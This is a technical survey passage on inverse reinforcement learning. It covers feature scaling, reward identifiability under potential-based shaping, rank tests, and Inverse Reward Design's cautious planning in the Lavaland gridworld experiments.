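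Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, sought a method whose results do not depend on the scale of the features. Their learner adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between its own action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. An ordinary gradient step depends on the units of the weights, because it reduces this error as fast as possible for a given change in the weights. A natural gradient step does so for a given change in the policy instead.

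Let H be the matrix of derivatives of the action probabilities with respect to the weights. A small change Δ in the weights changes the policy by about HΔ, and the squared length of the policy change is about ΔᵀHᵀHΔ. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the pseudo-inverse of HᵀH, which acts as an inverse where one exists and returns zero elsewhere. With very small steps, the learner passes through the same sequence of policies regardless of the features' units or how the features are combined.

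The main test used 10 by 10 grids in which a move succeeded 70% of the time. Neu and Szepesvári built the rewards from five essentially random features, with true weights between −1 and 1, and gave the learners ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. They then replaced the features with random linear combinations of them, which could still express the true reward. In a third version, they added noise to each feature, up to half its maximum, so the true reward was generally no longer a linear combination of the features. The table shows the mean error of the learned policies. RPROP is a gradient method that adapts its step sizes, and the last column gives results for the margin version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

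| Features | Natural gradient | RPROP | Plain gradient | Abbeel and Ng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0051 | 0.0130 | 0.0011 | 0.0473 |
| Linearly transformed | 0 | 0.0110 | 0.0256 | 0.0702 |
| With added noise | 0.0163 | 0.0197 | 0.1377 | 0.2473 |

The transformation multiplied the plain gradient's error by more than 20 but left natural gradients and RPROP largely unaffected. The plain gradient was mainly slower and eventually converged to good policies. The evidence on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is weaker than the averages suggest, because its error on the original features had a standard deviation of 0.1476, three times the mean. However, Neu and Szepesvári gave it an advantage by scoring the best policy from its first 100 iterations.

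In a second test, a boat crossed a 4 by 4 grid of waypoints in changing wind. Sailing into the wind had a cost of 100,000, and the other five costs were between 1 and 4. Natural gradients again matched the expert better than the margin version did. With costs like these, a squared penalty on the weights would fall almost entirely on the weight for sailing into the wind.

Neu and Szepesvári also argue that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has a hidden assumption about scale. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0, 1), the learner's are (−0.1, 1), and both true weights are 0.7. The learner earns 0.63 to the expert's 0.70. If the true weight on the first feature is 70 instead, the learner earns −6.3, although its feature expectations match the expert's just as closely. The theorem is still correct, because it bounds the loss by ‖w‖ε and ‖w‖ is now about 70, but the bound is useful only if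 the observer has chosen units in which the true weights are moderate. Bounds on errors in the weights have a similar limitation. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that one such bound uses ordinary Euclidean distance and ignores the directions the features span, and aims instead for a reward that approximately preserves the players' behaviour.

Natural gradients make the fitted policy independent of units, but they do not determine how to divide cost between distance and time. At a constant 60 km/h, shifting cost from one to the other leaves every policy unchanged, so HᵀH has no inverse. Using its pseudo-inverse rules out movement at right angles to the feature differences, and that direction depends on the units. A learner that starts from zero weights therefore splits the cost equally if time is measured in minutes, but puts nearly all of it on time if time is measured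 in seconds, even though its policies are the same throughout training in both cases.

The method may also scale poorly. Choi and Kim found that natural gradients did much worse than plain ones on larger problems. With 36 weights, the value lost was 2.49 for natural gradients and 0.15 for plain ones. With 1,024 weights, it was 10.97 and 1.91. Choi and Kim suspect that the measure of distance between policies becomes ineffective when there are many weights.

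### Standardized features

The simplest remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation before applying the penalty, so that any unit of time gives the same answer. In the demonstrations at 60 km/h, distance in kilometres and time in minutes have equal standard deviations, so the learner always returns a = b = 0.5.

That answer now depends on where the demonstrations took place. If the same drivers had used only 30 km/h roads, each kilometre would have taken two minutes, and the standardized penalty would have given a minute half the weight of a kilometre. The speed limit alone would have changed the inferred trade-off between time and distance.

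Different ways of standardizing features can give different results. In *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, Larsson and Wallin (2025) fitted linear regressions with an absolute-value penalty to four datasets, first dividing each feature by its standard deviation and then, in a separate fit, by its largest absolute value. On one dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients under the first method all had coefficients of zero under the second.

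They mainly study features that are either 0 or 1, such as whether a route crosses a toll bridge. Without scaling, the penalty shrinks the weights of rare features more. In a simulation where the features had equal true effects, one that had the same value in 99% of the examples consistently received a coefficient of zero. In the simplest case, dividing each feature by its standard deviation corrects this for a squared penalty, and dividing by its variance does so for an absolute-value penalty. Both corrections make the estimates noisier. If a learner uses both penalties, no scaling of this kind works, and the observer has to adjust the penalty on each weight separately.

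*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) applies both penalties to each change in the weights, so that training changes the most important features first. Which features count as important then depends partly on their scale.

Larsson and Wallin conclude that normalization is part of the model. Comparing a toll bridge with kilometres requires deciding how many kilometres matter as much as one bridge, and they recommend basing that decision on knowledge of the subject where possible.

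### Penalizing the reward instead of the weights

An observer can avoid the dependence on features altogether by penalizing the size of the rewards. Averaged over some reference set of moves, the squared reward is

E[(w·φ)²] = wᵀΣw, where Σ = E[φφᵀ]

If φ becomes Mφ, then Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, and the penalty on any given reward function doesn't change. That penalty depends only on the reference set.

The demonstrations, an obvious reference set, cannot determine the split between distance and time because every kilometre in them takes one minute. Each kilometre therefore lowers the reward by a + b, so the penalty per kilometre is (a + b)² = 1 for every split.

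The same problem arises whenever a penalty uses only the variation that explains the demonstrated choices. Let C be the covariance matrix of route features, computed over the routes available between the same endpoints. As with the taxi routes, the unidentified directions v are those with vᵀCv = 0. No variance can be negative, so this implies Cv = 0, and for any number c

(w + cv)ᵀC(w + cv) = wᵀCw

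The penalty is therefore constant along every unidentified direction. A penalty on the squared reward itself can narrow the weights slightly further, because adding a constant to every reward usually changes the penalty.

Amari and colleagues find the same limit in linear regression. They compare two versions of the natural gradient, both based on the Fisher information, which measures how much the predictions change when the weights do. When they compute it over the whole population of possible examples, training ends at the fit with the smallest average squared prediction in that population. When they compute it from the training examples alone, training ends at the fit with the shortest weight vector, as with ordinary gradient descent. The population version does better when the data are noisy or when the true weights lie mainly along directions in which the features vary little, while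 ordinary gradient descent does better when the data are clean and the true weights are evenly spread.

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) penalizes the squared reward over a mixture of the expert's and the learner's moves, for stability. A penalty on the expert's moves alone leaves the best reward unbounded, while the mixture keeps it between −1/c and 1/c, where c is the strength of the penalty. The observer's choice of c sets the scale of the reward. The mixture would not help with the distance and time problem, because a learner that practises on the same roads also drives at 60 km/h.

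The reference set has to include other speeds to determine the split. Suppose the observer adds roads with a speed of 120 km/h, where the cost per kilometre is a + b/2. The penalty is smallest when this cost is zero, which requires a = −1 and b = 2. These weights reward distance, and the learner takes the fast route. If the observer adds roads with a speed of 30 km/h instead, the solution is a = 2 and b = −1, and the learner takes the short route. Ruling out negative costs gives more sensible weights, with all the cost on time in the first case and on distance in the second. But the route still depends on the observer's arbitrary choice of which speeds to add, even though the penalty does not depend on the features.

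### Priors in meaningful units

The third remedy is to put a prior on the weights, using units that have a meaning outside the model. Suppose fuel and wear cost 15 cents per kilometre, and a survey finds that drivers would pay 30 cents to save a minute. Then b = 2a, and with a + b = 1 the fast route costs 13.3 and the short one 12. The fast route is cheaper only if b > 4a, which at 15 cents per kilometre means valuing time at more than 36 euros an hour. Recording time in seconds would not change this threshold. If the observer later transforms the features by M, the prior has to change too, so a penalty wᵀΛw on the old weights becomes w'ᵀMΛMᵀw' on the new ones.

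A good prior can greatly improve the weights without improving behaviour. When Choi and Kim gave a policy-matching learner with 36 weights the correct normal prior, the distance to the true weights fell from 3.77 to 0.48, but the value lost hardly changed.

Priors can also describe relations between rewards. Ramachandran and Amir built such a prior for adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure. They expected situations that differ in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, to have related rewards because the door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure.

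A firmer option is to impose an exact condition on the reward, such as a fixed cost for a minute of waiting. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows when such linear conditions select exactly one reward for a soft-optimal expert, even if the reward is not linear in features. At least one reward that fits must satisfy all the conditions, and any change to the reward that preserves the fit must violate at least one of them. In the example, requiring a kilometre at 60 km/h to cost 1 would not narrow the choice of weights, because every split already satisfies it. Fixing the cost of a minute would determine both weights.

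### Few switches and few features

Some priors concern the reward's structure rather than its size. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal experts who face a deadline and a reward that can change from step to step. Allowing the reward to change makes it much more ambiguous, because the policy then leaves one number undetermined for every state at every step.

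Their first prior assumes that the reward rarely changes. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline and finds the longest final stretch of time that a single fixed reward can explain. It then repeats the search on the time before that stretch. Because each stretch is as long as possible, the algorithm finds an explanation with the fewest possible switches, and it does so in polynomial time. Several rewards may still fit within a stretch, in which case the algorithm picks one.

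Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid with 50 steps and five switches at random times. Given the exact policy, it found all five switches at the right times for each of ten reward functions. It did equally well with 8 million demonstrations, but it found an average of 3.5 switches with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. When data are scarce, the prior leads to a simpler explanation, so finding few switches is weak evidence that the expert's preferences were stable.

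The second prior assumes that the rewards at all steps are weighted sums of the same few unknown features. If each column of a matrix holds the reward at one step, the number of features required is the rank of the matrix. Minimizing the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimize the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute. They give no condition that guarantees recovering the true reward this way.

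In Shehab and colleagues' test, the true reward combined a home square and a water square, with weights that drifted over time. The method recovered both features well, but only after they aligned its output with the true features, because any two independent combinations of "home" and "water" describe the same rewards equally well. Predicting behaviour does not require this alignment. On a grid with new barriers, the learned reward gave the expert's behaviour an average log-likelihood of −1.252, close to the −1.250 of the true reward. Copying the old policy gave −1.285, and a maximum-entropy method that knew the true features but assumed a fixed reward gave −1.324.

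The table compares these priors with penalties on the weights, for features that are not collinear over all possible roads or states.

| What the observer prefers | Changes with the units of features | Changes when features rotate |
|---|---|---|
| Small squared weights | Yes | No |
| Small absolute weights | Yes | Yes |
| Few non-zero weights | No | Yes |
| Few switches in the reward over time | No | No |
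| Low rank of the rewards over time | No | No |

The number of switches and the rank depend only on the reward functions, so no invertible change of features affects them. When drivers' preferences are constant, every split of the cost between distance and time gives a reward with no switches and a rank of one, so neither prior helps choose between the two.

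## Landmarks on a grid: reward shaping inside the span

When every road has a speed of 60 km/h, moving weight from distance to time leaves the reward of every move unchanged. Weights can also be undetermined when a shift changes the reward of individual moves, as long as the changes add up to the same total whatever the agent does. Potential-based shaping describes these changes.

### Why shaping cancels

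Choose any function ψ that assigns a number to each state, and add ψ(s) − γψ(s′) to the reward of every move from s to s′. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

Σₜ γᵗ [ψ(sₜ) − γψ(sₜ₊₁)] = ψ(s₀)

because the amount subtracted on each step comes back, equally discounted, on the next. Only the value at the starting state remains, and the agent's choices cannot affect it. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that adding such a term leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Designers use this to give a learning agent intermediate rewards without changing what it should learn.

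An observer of one particular environment faces a somewhat wider ambiguity, as Cao and colleagues point out. There the additions only have to cancel on average over the possible next states. For a linear reward, a change ξ in the weights is therefore an unidentified direction if some function ψ satisfies

ξ·φ(s,a) = ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′) | s,a]

for every state s and action a. For a soft-optimal expert without a deadline who can reach every state, there are no other unidentified directions.

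### Three cells from the goal

Suppose an agent is in a corridor, three cells from a goal, and stays at the goal once it arrives. On each step before then, it can move forward or wait. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and d(s) is the distance from state s to the goal. The table gives the discounted totals of two features that both seem to measure progress.

| Behaviour | Total of d(s) − 0.9d(s′) | Total of d(s) − d(s′) |
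|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 3.00 | 2.71 |
| Wait one step, then walk | 3.00 | 2.44 |
| Wait forever | 3.00 | 0.00 |

The first feature is a shaping term with ψ = d, so its discounted total is the starting distance whatever the agent does. Even an agent that waits forever collects 0.3 on every step, for a discounted total of 3. The weight on this feature therefore cannot be inferred from any demonstration. The second feature has the same form without the discount factor, but its weight does affect behavior. A positive weight gives the agent a reason to hurry, and a negative weight gives it a reason to stay away.

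Few people would choose the first feature on purpose, but two sensible features can combine to give it. Suppose the observer records the progress made on each step, d(s) − d(s′), and the distance at the start of the step, d(s). Then

0.9 [d(s) − d(s′)] + 0.1 d(s) = d(s) − 0.9d(s′)

so the weights can move in the direction (0.9, 0.1) without any effect on behaviour. An agent that earns 0.9 for each cell of progress behaves exactly like one that loses 0.1 per step for each cell still to go. For the direct walk the first agent's total is 2.44 and the second's is −0.56. If they wait one step first, the totals are 2.20 and −0.80. The difference is 3 both times. The two features are not collinear, and looking at their values would not expose the problem, which arises only in combination with the moves and the discount factor.

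A second demonstrator with a different discount factor would resolve the ambiguity. With γ = 0.99, the unidentified direction is (0.99, 0.01) rather than (0.9, 0.1), so the two demonstrators together determine both weights.

A deadline would also help, because it would make the first feature's weight affect behaviour. If the run stops after three steps, the sum no longer cancels completely, and the first feature totals 3 − 0.729d(s₃), where s₃ is the final state. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets 3, but one that waits first ends one cell short and gets 2.27.

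### The treadmill

The observer's definition of progress determines whether the ambiguity in the corridor does harm. The feature could count forward steps instead of measuring the change in distance. In the corridor the two definitions agree, and the unidentified direction is the same.

If we put a treadmill at the starting cell, forward steps on it lead nowhere, but the agent that earns 0.9 per forward step can collect 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9 by staying on it forever, compared with 2.44 for walking to the goal. The agent that loses 0.1 per cell of distance would lose 3 on the treadmill and only 0.56 by walking. The two sets of weights now favour opposite actions, even though we could not distinguish them using any demonstration in the corridor. If the feature measured the actual change in distance, staying on the treadmill would earn nothing and both agents would still prefer to walk.

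Changes in dynamics less contrived than the treadmill can also cause wrong predictions. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study which learned rewards carry over to new transition probabilities and new safety limits. They prove that the rewards that fit the demonstrations all give the right behaviour under every small change in the probabilities and any level of the limits only if they differ from the true reward by at most a constant. Any other shaping term within the span will lead to wrong predictions after some change, although a particular change may be harmless.

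### A rank test

The same paper turns the condition on ξ into a calculation. Let Φ be the matrix of features, with one row for each pair of state and action. Let D be a matrix with the same rows and one column per state. The row of D for the pair (s,a) has a 1 in the column for s, minus γ times the probability of each next state. Multiplying D by a vector of values ψ gives exactly the right-hand side of the condition, so the columns of D generate all the shaping terms. The reward is fully determined if

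rank [Φ, D] = rank Φ + rank D

where [Φ, D] is the two matrices side by side. If the joint rank falls short, the shortfall is the number of independent shaping terms that the features can express. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the test as a sufficient condition. When the weights can take any value, it is also necessary, since every overlap gives a second reward that fits.

The corridor has four cells and two actions, so the matrices have eight rows. D has rank 4, and the features for progress and distance have rank 2. The joint rank is 5 instead of 6, which leaves one free direction. If the observer drops the distance feature, the joint rank is still 5, which now equals the sum of the two ranks (4 + 1), so the weight on progress is determined.

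Replacing rank Φ by the number of features would make the test catch collinear features too.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour applied the test to a 6 by 6 grid with two sets of features. A separate feature for each of the 20 boundary squares passed, but a separate feature for each of the 36 squares failed. The larger set failed partly because its features sum to one, so giving each the weight c produces a constant reward c, which is the shaping term with ψ = c/(1−γ). The boundary features are all zero in the interior, so no choice of weights produces a nonzero constant reward.

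Their full test has extra columns for safety limits, because a limit can hide a preference. In one example, an agent would choose one of two actions 88% of the time, but a limit allows it to do so at most 75% of the time. An observer who ignored the limit would infer a reward difference of 1.1 between the actions, when the true difference is 2.

### Three grids without features

A deadline can remove most of the ambiguity even without features. In the grid experiments of Shehab and colleagues, each move succeeds 90% of the time, and otherwise the agent lands on a random neighbouring square or stays where it is. With 15 steps on an open grid, the rewards were determined up to a constant added to all 100 of them, whichever square the agent started from.

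This is mostly because the run ends. On the last step there is no future to consider, so the agent's action probabilities determine the differences in immediate reward between the actions on each square, leaving one unknown number per square. On earlier steps the agent also chooses between squares with different rewards to come, and those choices determine how the unknown numbers compare. The precise condition, from Cao and colleagues, is that the agent's possible action sequences must produce enough different patterns of time spent in each state to separate all the states.

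The open grid passes partly because the agent sometimes stays put. When Shehab and colleagues removed that possibility, more than a constant became undetermined. They do not explain the change, but a proof by Cao and colleagues about environments with a regular cycle suggests why. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard and the agent has to move on every step, it alternates between black and white whatever it does. It therefore collects any bonus for black squares on every second step of every run. An observer who included square colour as a feature could never learn its weight, even though the colour changes on every step.

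Barriers can also leave more of the reward undetermined than a constant. On the grid with the wall, the agent starts in the lower left corner and can only go up until it has passed the end of the wall. It has no decision to make on the way, so the rewards there add the same amount to every run. On a third grid, the agent starts in a strip that it can leave but not re-enter, and the rewards in the strip can change without changing the policy.

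### Two landmarks

Shehab and colleagues added the burger joint and the charging station to the grid with the wall because they wanted to know where to put landmarks to find out how much an agent values each one.

The two distances vary over the whole grid, so changing their weights cannot alter the rewards beside the wall without also altering rewards elsewhere. Adding a third feature that marks the squares beside the wall would bring the ambiguity back.

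Of the four placements, the one that left a constant undetermined must have the landmarks in opposite corners, because no other placement allows a weighted sum of the two distances to be constant. Each step to the right changes both distances by one. If the weights are equal, the changes cancel on every such step only if the agent always moves toward one landmark and away from the other, so the landmarks must lie on the left and right edges. They must also lie on the top and bottom edges, by the same argument for steps up. If the weights are opposite, the changes cancel only if every step takes the agent toward both landmarks or away from both, so the landmarks would have to share a square.

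Shehab and colleagues conclude that the true reward can be recovered exactly for all four placements, arguing that the features never express a constant. This conclusion holds for three placements but contradicts their own result for the exceptional one, where the constant is exactly what the features and the free directions have in common.

A free constant sounds harmless, and for predicting behaviour on this grid it is. But it defeats the purpose of the experiment. Write w₁ and w₂ for the weights on the two negative distances. With the landmarks in opposite corners, d₁ and d₂ sum to 8 and the reward is

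−w₁d₁ − w₂d₂ = −(w₁ − w₂)d₁ − 8w₂

so behaviour determines only w₁ − w₂. An agent with weights (1, 0) wants to be near the burger joint and doesn't care about the charging station. An agent with weights (0, −1) doesn't care about burgers and wants to get away from the charging station. On this grid they behave identically. If someone moves the charging station to the centre, the first agent still heads for the burger joint, while the second is equally happy in any corner.

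Unlike in the usual case of a free constant, moving a landmark here changes the features themselves. The reward on the old grid was known up to a constant, but the new reward depends on how the old one was divided between the two features.

### Features the agent cannot influence

The colour of the square in the chessboard example belongs to a larger class of features whose course the agent cannot affect. The weather is the obvious case. Let z be today's weather and g(z) a feature that depends only on it, such as whether it is raining. Define ψ(z) as the expected discounted total of g from today on. This total consists of today's value and the discounted total from tomorrow on, so

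g(z) = ψ(z) − γE[ψ(z′) | z]

The agent's actions do not change tomorrow's weather, so the expectation is the same for every action. This is the condition for an unidentified direction. The feature is a shaping term, and no number of demonstrations can determine its weight.

Demonstrations in other environments usually help with shaping terms, but not here. Rolland and colleagues prove in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if some part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of experts can determine an unrestricted reward, even up to a constant. The result holds even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments, because g is still a shaping term in each one, with a different function ψ.

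The problem affects only the part of the reward that depends on the weather alone. Suppose a commuter cycles on 80% of dry days and 20% of rainy days, and otherwise takes the bus. The features record whether it rains, whether the commuter cycles, and whether the commuter cycles in the rain. With λ = 1, the weight on cycling is the log odds of cycling on dry days, log 4 ≈ 1.39. On rainy days the log odds are −1.39, so the weight on cycling in the rain is the difference, −2.77. The commuter clearly dislikes cycling in the rain, but the weight on rain itself could be anything, so they may love rain or hate it.

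For most predictions, it does not matter that the reward is undetermined. Rolland and colleagues simulated a grid of 100 squares with a wind that pushes the agent one square in one of four directions. They observed experts who each acted under a different distribution of winds. Each additional expert narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four experts, and further experts added nothing. The reward was still undetermined, but a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new distribution of winds. Rolland and colleagues suspect that it took four experts because the wind has four directions.

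This is consistent with the theorem that only a constant carries over safely, because the theorem covers all small changes to the transition probabilities, including those that give the agent some influence over the wind. A preference for one wind direction has no consequences as long as the agent can't influence the wind. The weight on rain would start to matter if the commuter could move to a drier city.

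### An investing firm

Rolland and colleagues also tested a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The state consists of the firm's capital k and its productivity, which changes at random. They divided each into 20 levels, which gives 400 states. They used two environments that differ in how volatile productivity is.

Without features, the matrix for the two environments had rank 552, but determining the reward up to a constant would have required rank 799. The reward was then restricted to three features: output, the capital that remains after depreciation, and investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The matrix that includes the features had rank 803, the highest possible with 800 unknown values and 3 unknown weights, so the weights were determined exactly. None of the three features depends on productivity alone. Adding one that did would have left its weight undetermined.

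However, the model as written contains another shaping term. Next period's capital k′ is the capital that remains after depreciation plus investment, and both are features. With ψ = k, the shaping term k − γk′ is therefore a weighted sum of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that capital loses 10% of its value each period and that γ is 0.9. The remaining capital is then 0.9k, and

k − 0.9k′ = 0.211 × (remaining capital) − 0.9 × (investment)

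up to rounding. A firm with weights of 1, 1.211 and −1.9 would invest exactly like one with the true weights. It earns more from the capital it holds and pays more to acquire it, and the two effects cancel over time. More volatile productivity does not change this relation, so a second firm with the same discount factor and depreciation rate does not help.

The reported rank is possible only if the simulation departs from these formulas. It probably does so because it allows only 20 levels of capital, so next period's capital is usually a little more or less than remaining capital plus investment. If so, two of the three weights were identified only because of rounding, and a finer grid would make them harder to tell apart. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in estimated transition probabilities can easily change a matrix's rank. They give a stricter test for estimated probabilities,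 which requires the matrix to be further from losing rank than the errors could account for.

### Separating choice from chance

The taxi-route test checks whether a total is the same on every route between the same endpoints, but it works only if moves are deterministic. When outcomes are partly random, a total can vary from run to run and still carry no information about the agent. For example, if it rains on half of all days, the rain feature has a variance of 0.25, but its weight is still unidentified.

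In their 2026 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour separate the variation that comes from the agent's choices from the variation that comes from chance. Their tool is the feature advantage A_φ(s,a). For each feature, it is the expected total after taking action a in state s, minus the average of that total over the actions the agent might have taken there. They show that the curvature of the fitting problem is

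H = (1/λ) Σₜ E[A_φ(sₜ,aₜ) A_φ(sₜ,aₜ)ᵀ]

For a change ξ in the weights, ξᵀHξ is the sum of the expected squares of ξ·A_φ, divided by λ. It is zero only if all actions lead to the same expected total of ξ·φ in every situation that can occur. The unidentified directions are therefore the kernel of H, the set of vectors ξ for which Hξ = 0.

For the commuter, with one decision per day, the matrix is as follows.

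| | Rain | Cycling | Cycling in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cycling | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Cycling in the rain | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The commuter's choice between cycling and the bus doesn't affect the rain, so the feature advantage of rain is always zero. The feature advantage of cycling is 0.2 or −0.8 on dry days and 0.8 or −0.2 on rainy days, with a mean square of 0.16 in both cases. The mean square for cycling in the rain is half that, because it can happen only on rainy days. The lower right block is invertible, so the other two weights are identified.

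The kernel of H consists of potential-based shaping, changes to the reward of events that never occur (such as entering a square the agent cannot reach), and sums of the two. The agents in the paper have a deadline and do not discount, so ψ can differ at each step and must be zero after the last one.

The kernel does not depend on the true weights. A soft-optimal agent gives every available action some probability, so the same events are possible whatever the weights are, and a shaping term gives no action an advantage under any policy. The true weights affect only the curvature in the other directions, which determines how quickly the estimates improve with more data. An observer can therefore find the unidentified directions by setting all the weights to zero. The soft-optimal agent then chooses every action with equal probability, so the observer can estimate its feature advantages by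 simulating random moves.

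## Unseen lava: features that never vary

An engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She writes a reward that works well on a map of lawns and dirt paths. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never considered, and drives straight into it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) use this example to ask what a robot should infer from a reward written for a different place.

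The data here are a reward Alice designed rather than demonstrations, but they leave the same gap. The robot behaves identically on a map without lava whether the weight on lava is 0 or −100, so Alice had no reason to get that weight right. Her reward is good evidence about grass and path length, which varied between the routes on her map, but the robot must rely on its prior alone for lava.

### What a designed reward reveals

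Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the training map. Let w̃ be the designed weights and w the true ones. A robot with weights w̃ takes each path with a probability proportional to exp(w̃·φ(path)), as in the taxi model, and φ̃ stands for its expected feature totals on the training map. The designer picks w̃ with a probability proportional to exp(βw·φ̃), where β expresses how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule then gives

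P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(βw·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior and Z(w) adds up exp(βw·φ̃) over all the rewards the designer could have written.

If no path on the training map touches lava, the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of Z(w). If the weights are independent under the prior, the posterior for the lava weight then equals its prior. The same is true if every path collects the same amount c of some feature. The numerator and every term of Z(w) then contain the factor exp(βcw_f), where w_f is that feature's weight, so the factor cancels. Without Z(w), any feature that was always present would look like something the designer valued.

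Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of candidate rewards. The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over paths, so that a designed reward gives the same posterior as maximum-entropy IRL with β demonstrations on the same map, with average features φ̃.

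### Planning for the worst weights

A robot that maximizes expected reward ignores how uncertain the lava weight is, because expected reward depends only on the posterior mean. Suppose the direct route crosses three lava cells and saves four steps, each worth 1, and the prior puts the lava weight anywhere between −5 and 5. The mean is zero, so the robot drives through the lava to gain 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and choose the path that does best under the least favourable of them:

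max over paths of minᵢ wᵢ·φ(path)

Measured against the detour, the direct route could now be worth as little as 4 − 15 = −11, so the robot goes around.

This kind of planning is sensitive to constants added to feature values, which ordinary planning can ignore. Suppose two options have feature values of 1 and 0, and the sampled weights are −1 and 2. The worst cases are −1 and 0, so the robot picks the second option. If we subtract 1 from both feature values, they become 0 and −1, the worst cases become 0 and −2, and the robot picks the first. The subtraction only moves the feature's zero point, which is usually arbitrary.

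The robot therefore needs a reference point, and the choice affects its behaviour here, although elsewhere it is only a convention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three options. Giving the starting state a reward of zero under all the sampled weights makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is uncertain. Measuring rewards relative to the average features from training makes it tend to reproduce those features. The third option subtracts the logarithm of a sum over all paths, which scores each path by its log probability under the sampled weights. The training average worked best in a preliminary test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because the test maps resembled the training map, and they expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

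They also found that picking the worst weights separately at each step was much more robust than picking them once for the whole path. Picking once requires a single sampled vector that gives a low reward to every kind of terrain, and a small sample may not contain one. Picking at each step requires only that, for each kind of terrain, some vector in the sample gives it a low reward, but it also makes the robot more cautious.

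### Four tests in Lavaland

The experiments used simulated grids. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted the runs in which each robot touched lava, comparing the cautious robot with one that simply maximized the designed reward.

In the simplest test, the robot had a feature that marked lava, and the designed weights were random. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, while the literal one often drove into it.

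The next test used collinear features, as the taxi data did. Two sensors each reported whether a cell was grass, dirt or target, and they always agreed during training. On the test map, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The literal robot could head for the lava if the lava was closer than the real target. The cautious robot preferred the target that both sensors agreed on.

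The last two tests had no lava feature. Each terrain produced 50 noisy readings with its own typical values, and the designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designed reward came from a linear regression on the raw readings, the cautious robot still avoided lava. Presumably, lava's readings differed from those of familiar terrain in directions that had hardly varied in training, and many weight vectors that penalized lava therefore also fitted the designed reward.

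Results were much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into grass, dirt or target. With several lava cells on a map, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one of them as the target. The labels left out the evidence that a cell was unfamiliar, so the robot planned its route without it. Inference about weights can protect a robot from new terrain only if the features distinguish that terrain from familiar terrain.

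These tests used simulated designers, so they do not show whether people make the kind of errors that the model assumes. The linear form is another limitation, because if the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weights would express the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, keeps the linear form but allows for features learned by another method.

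### The cost of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and suggest that the robot ask the designer about what it doesn't know.

Caution can also stop a robot from doing its job. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 and the only route crosses one tile of an unknown material, with a weight between −20 and 20. Going is worth between −10 and 30, and staying is worth 0, so a robot that plans for the worst reward stays. If the range were −5 to 5, it would go. The training data support neither range over the other, so the prior alone determines whether the robot does its job.

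The rule of Lazzati and Metelli, which minimizes the largest loss, gives a different answer. For a set R of rewards that fit the data, its general form is

x* = the x that minimizes max over r in R of L(r, x)

where x is whatever the observer has to choose and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. If x is a policy for a new environment, the loss is the value of the best policy under r minus the value of x under r. In the example, going loses at most 10, if the tile has a weight of −20. Staying loses at most 30, if the weight is 20. The robot goes. Missing a pot of gold now counts as a loss, just as driving into lava does. The loss also compares two policies under the same reward, so in tasks of fixed length a constant cancels and the robot needs no reference point.

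But the same rule can send a robot through lava. In the earlier example, with three lava cells, four saved steps and a lava weight between −5 and 5, the direct route loses at most 11 and the detour at most 19, so the robot takes the direct route. If the weight can be as low as −20, the direct route could lose 56, and the robot takes the detour. The rule protects against unknown hazards only if someone has specified that unfamiliar terrain could do much more harm than good.

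Lazzati and Metelli's criterion needs no probabilities over rewards, but the observer must know which rewards fit the data and what the reward will be used for. For planning, this includes knowing the transition probabilities of the new environment. The rewards must also be bounded, or the largest loss can be infinite, so Lazzati and Metelli restrict them to between 0 and 1. Applying the criterion also requires solving an optimization problem, whose difficulty depends on the data and the use.

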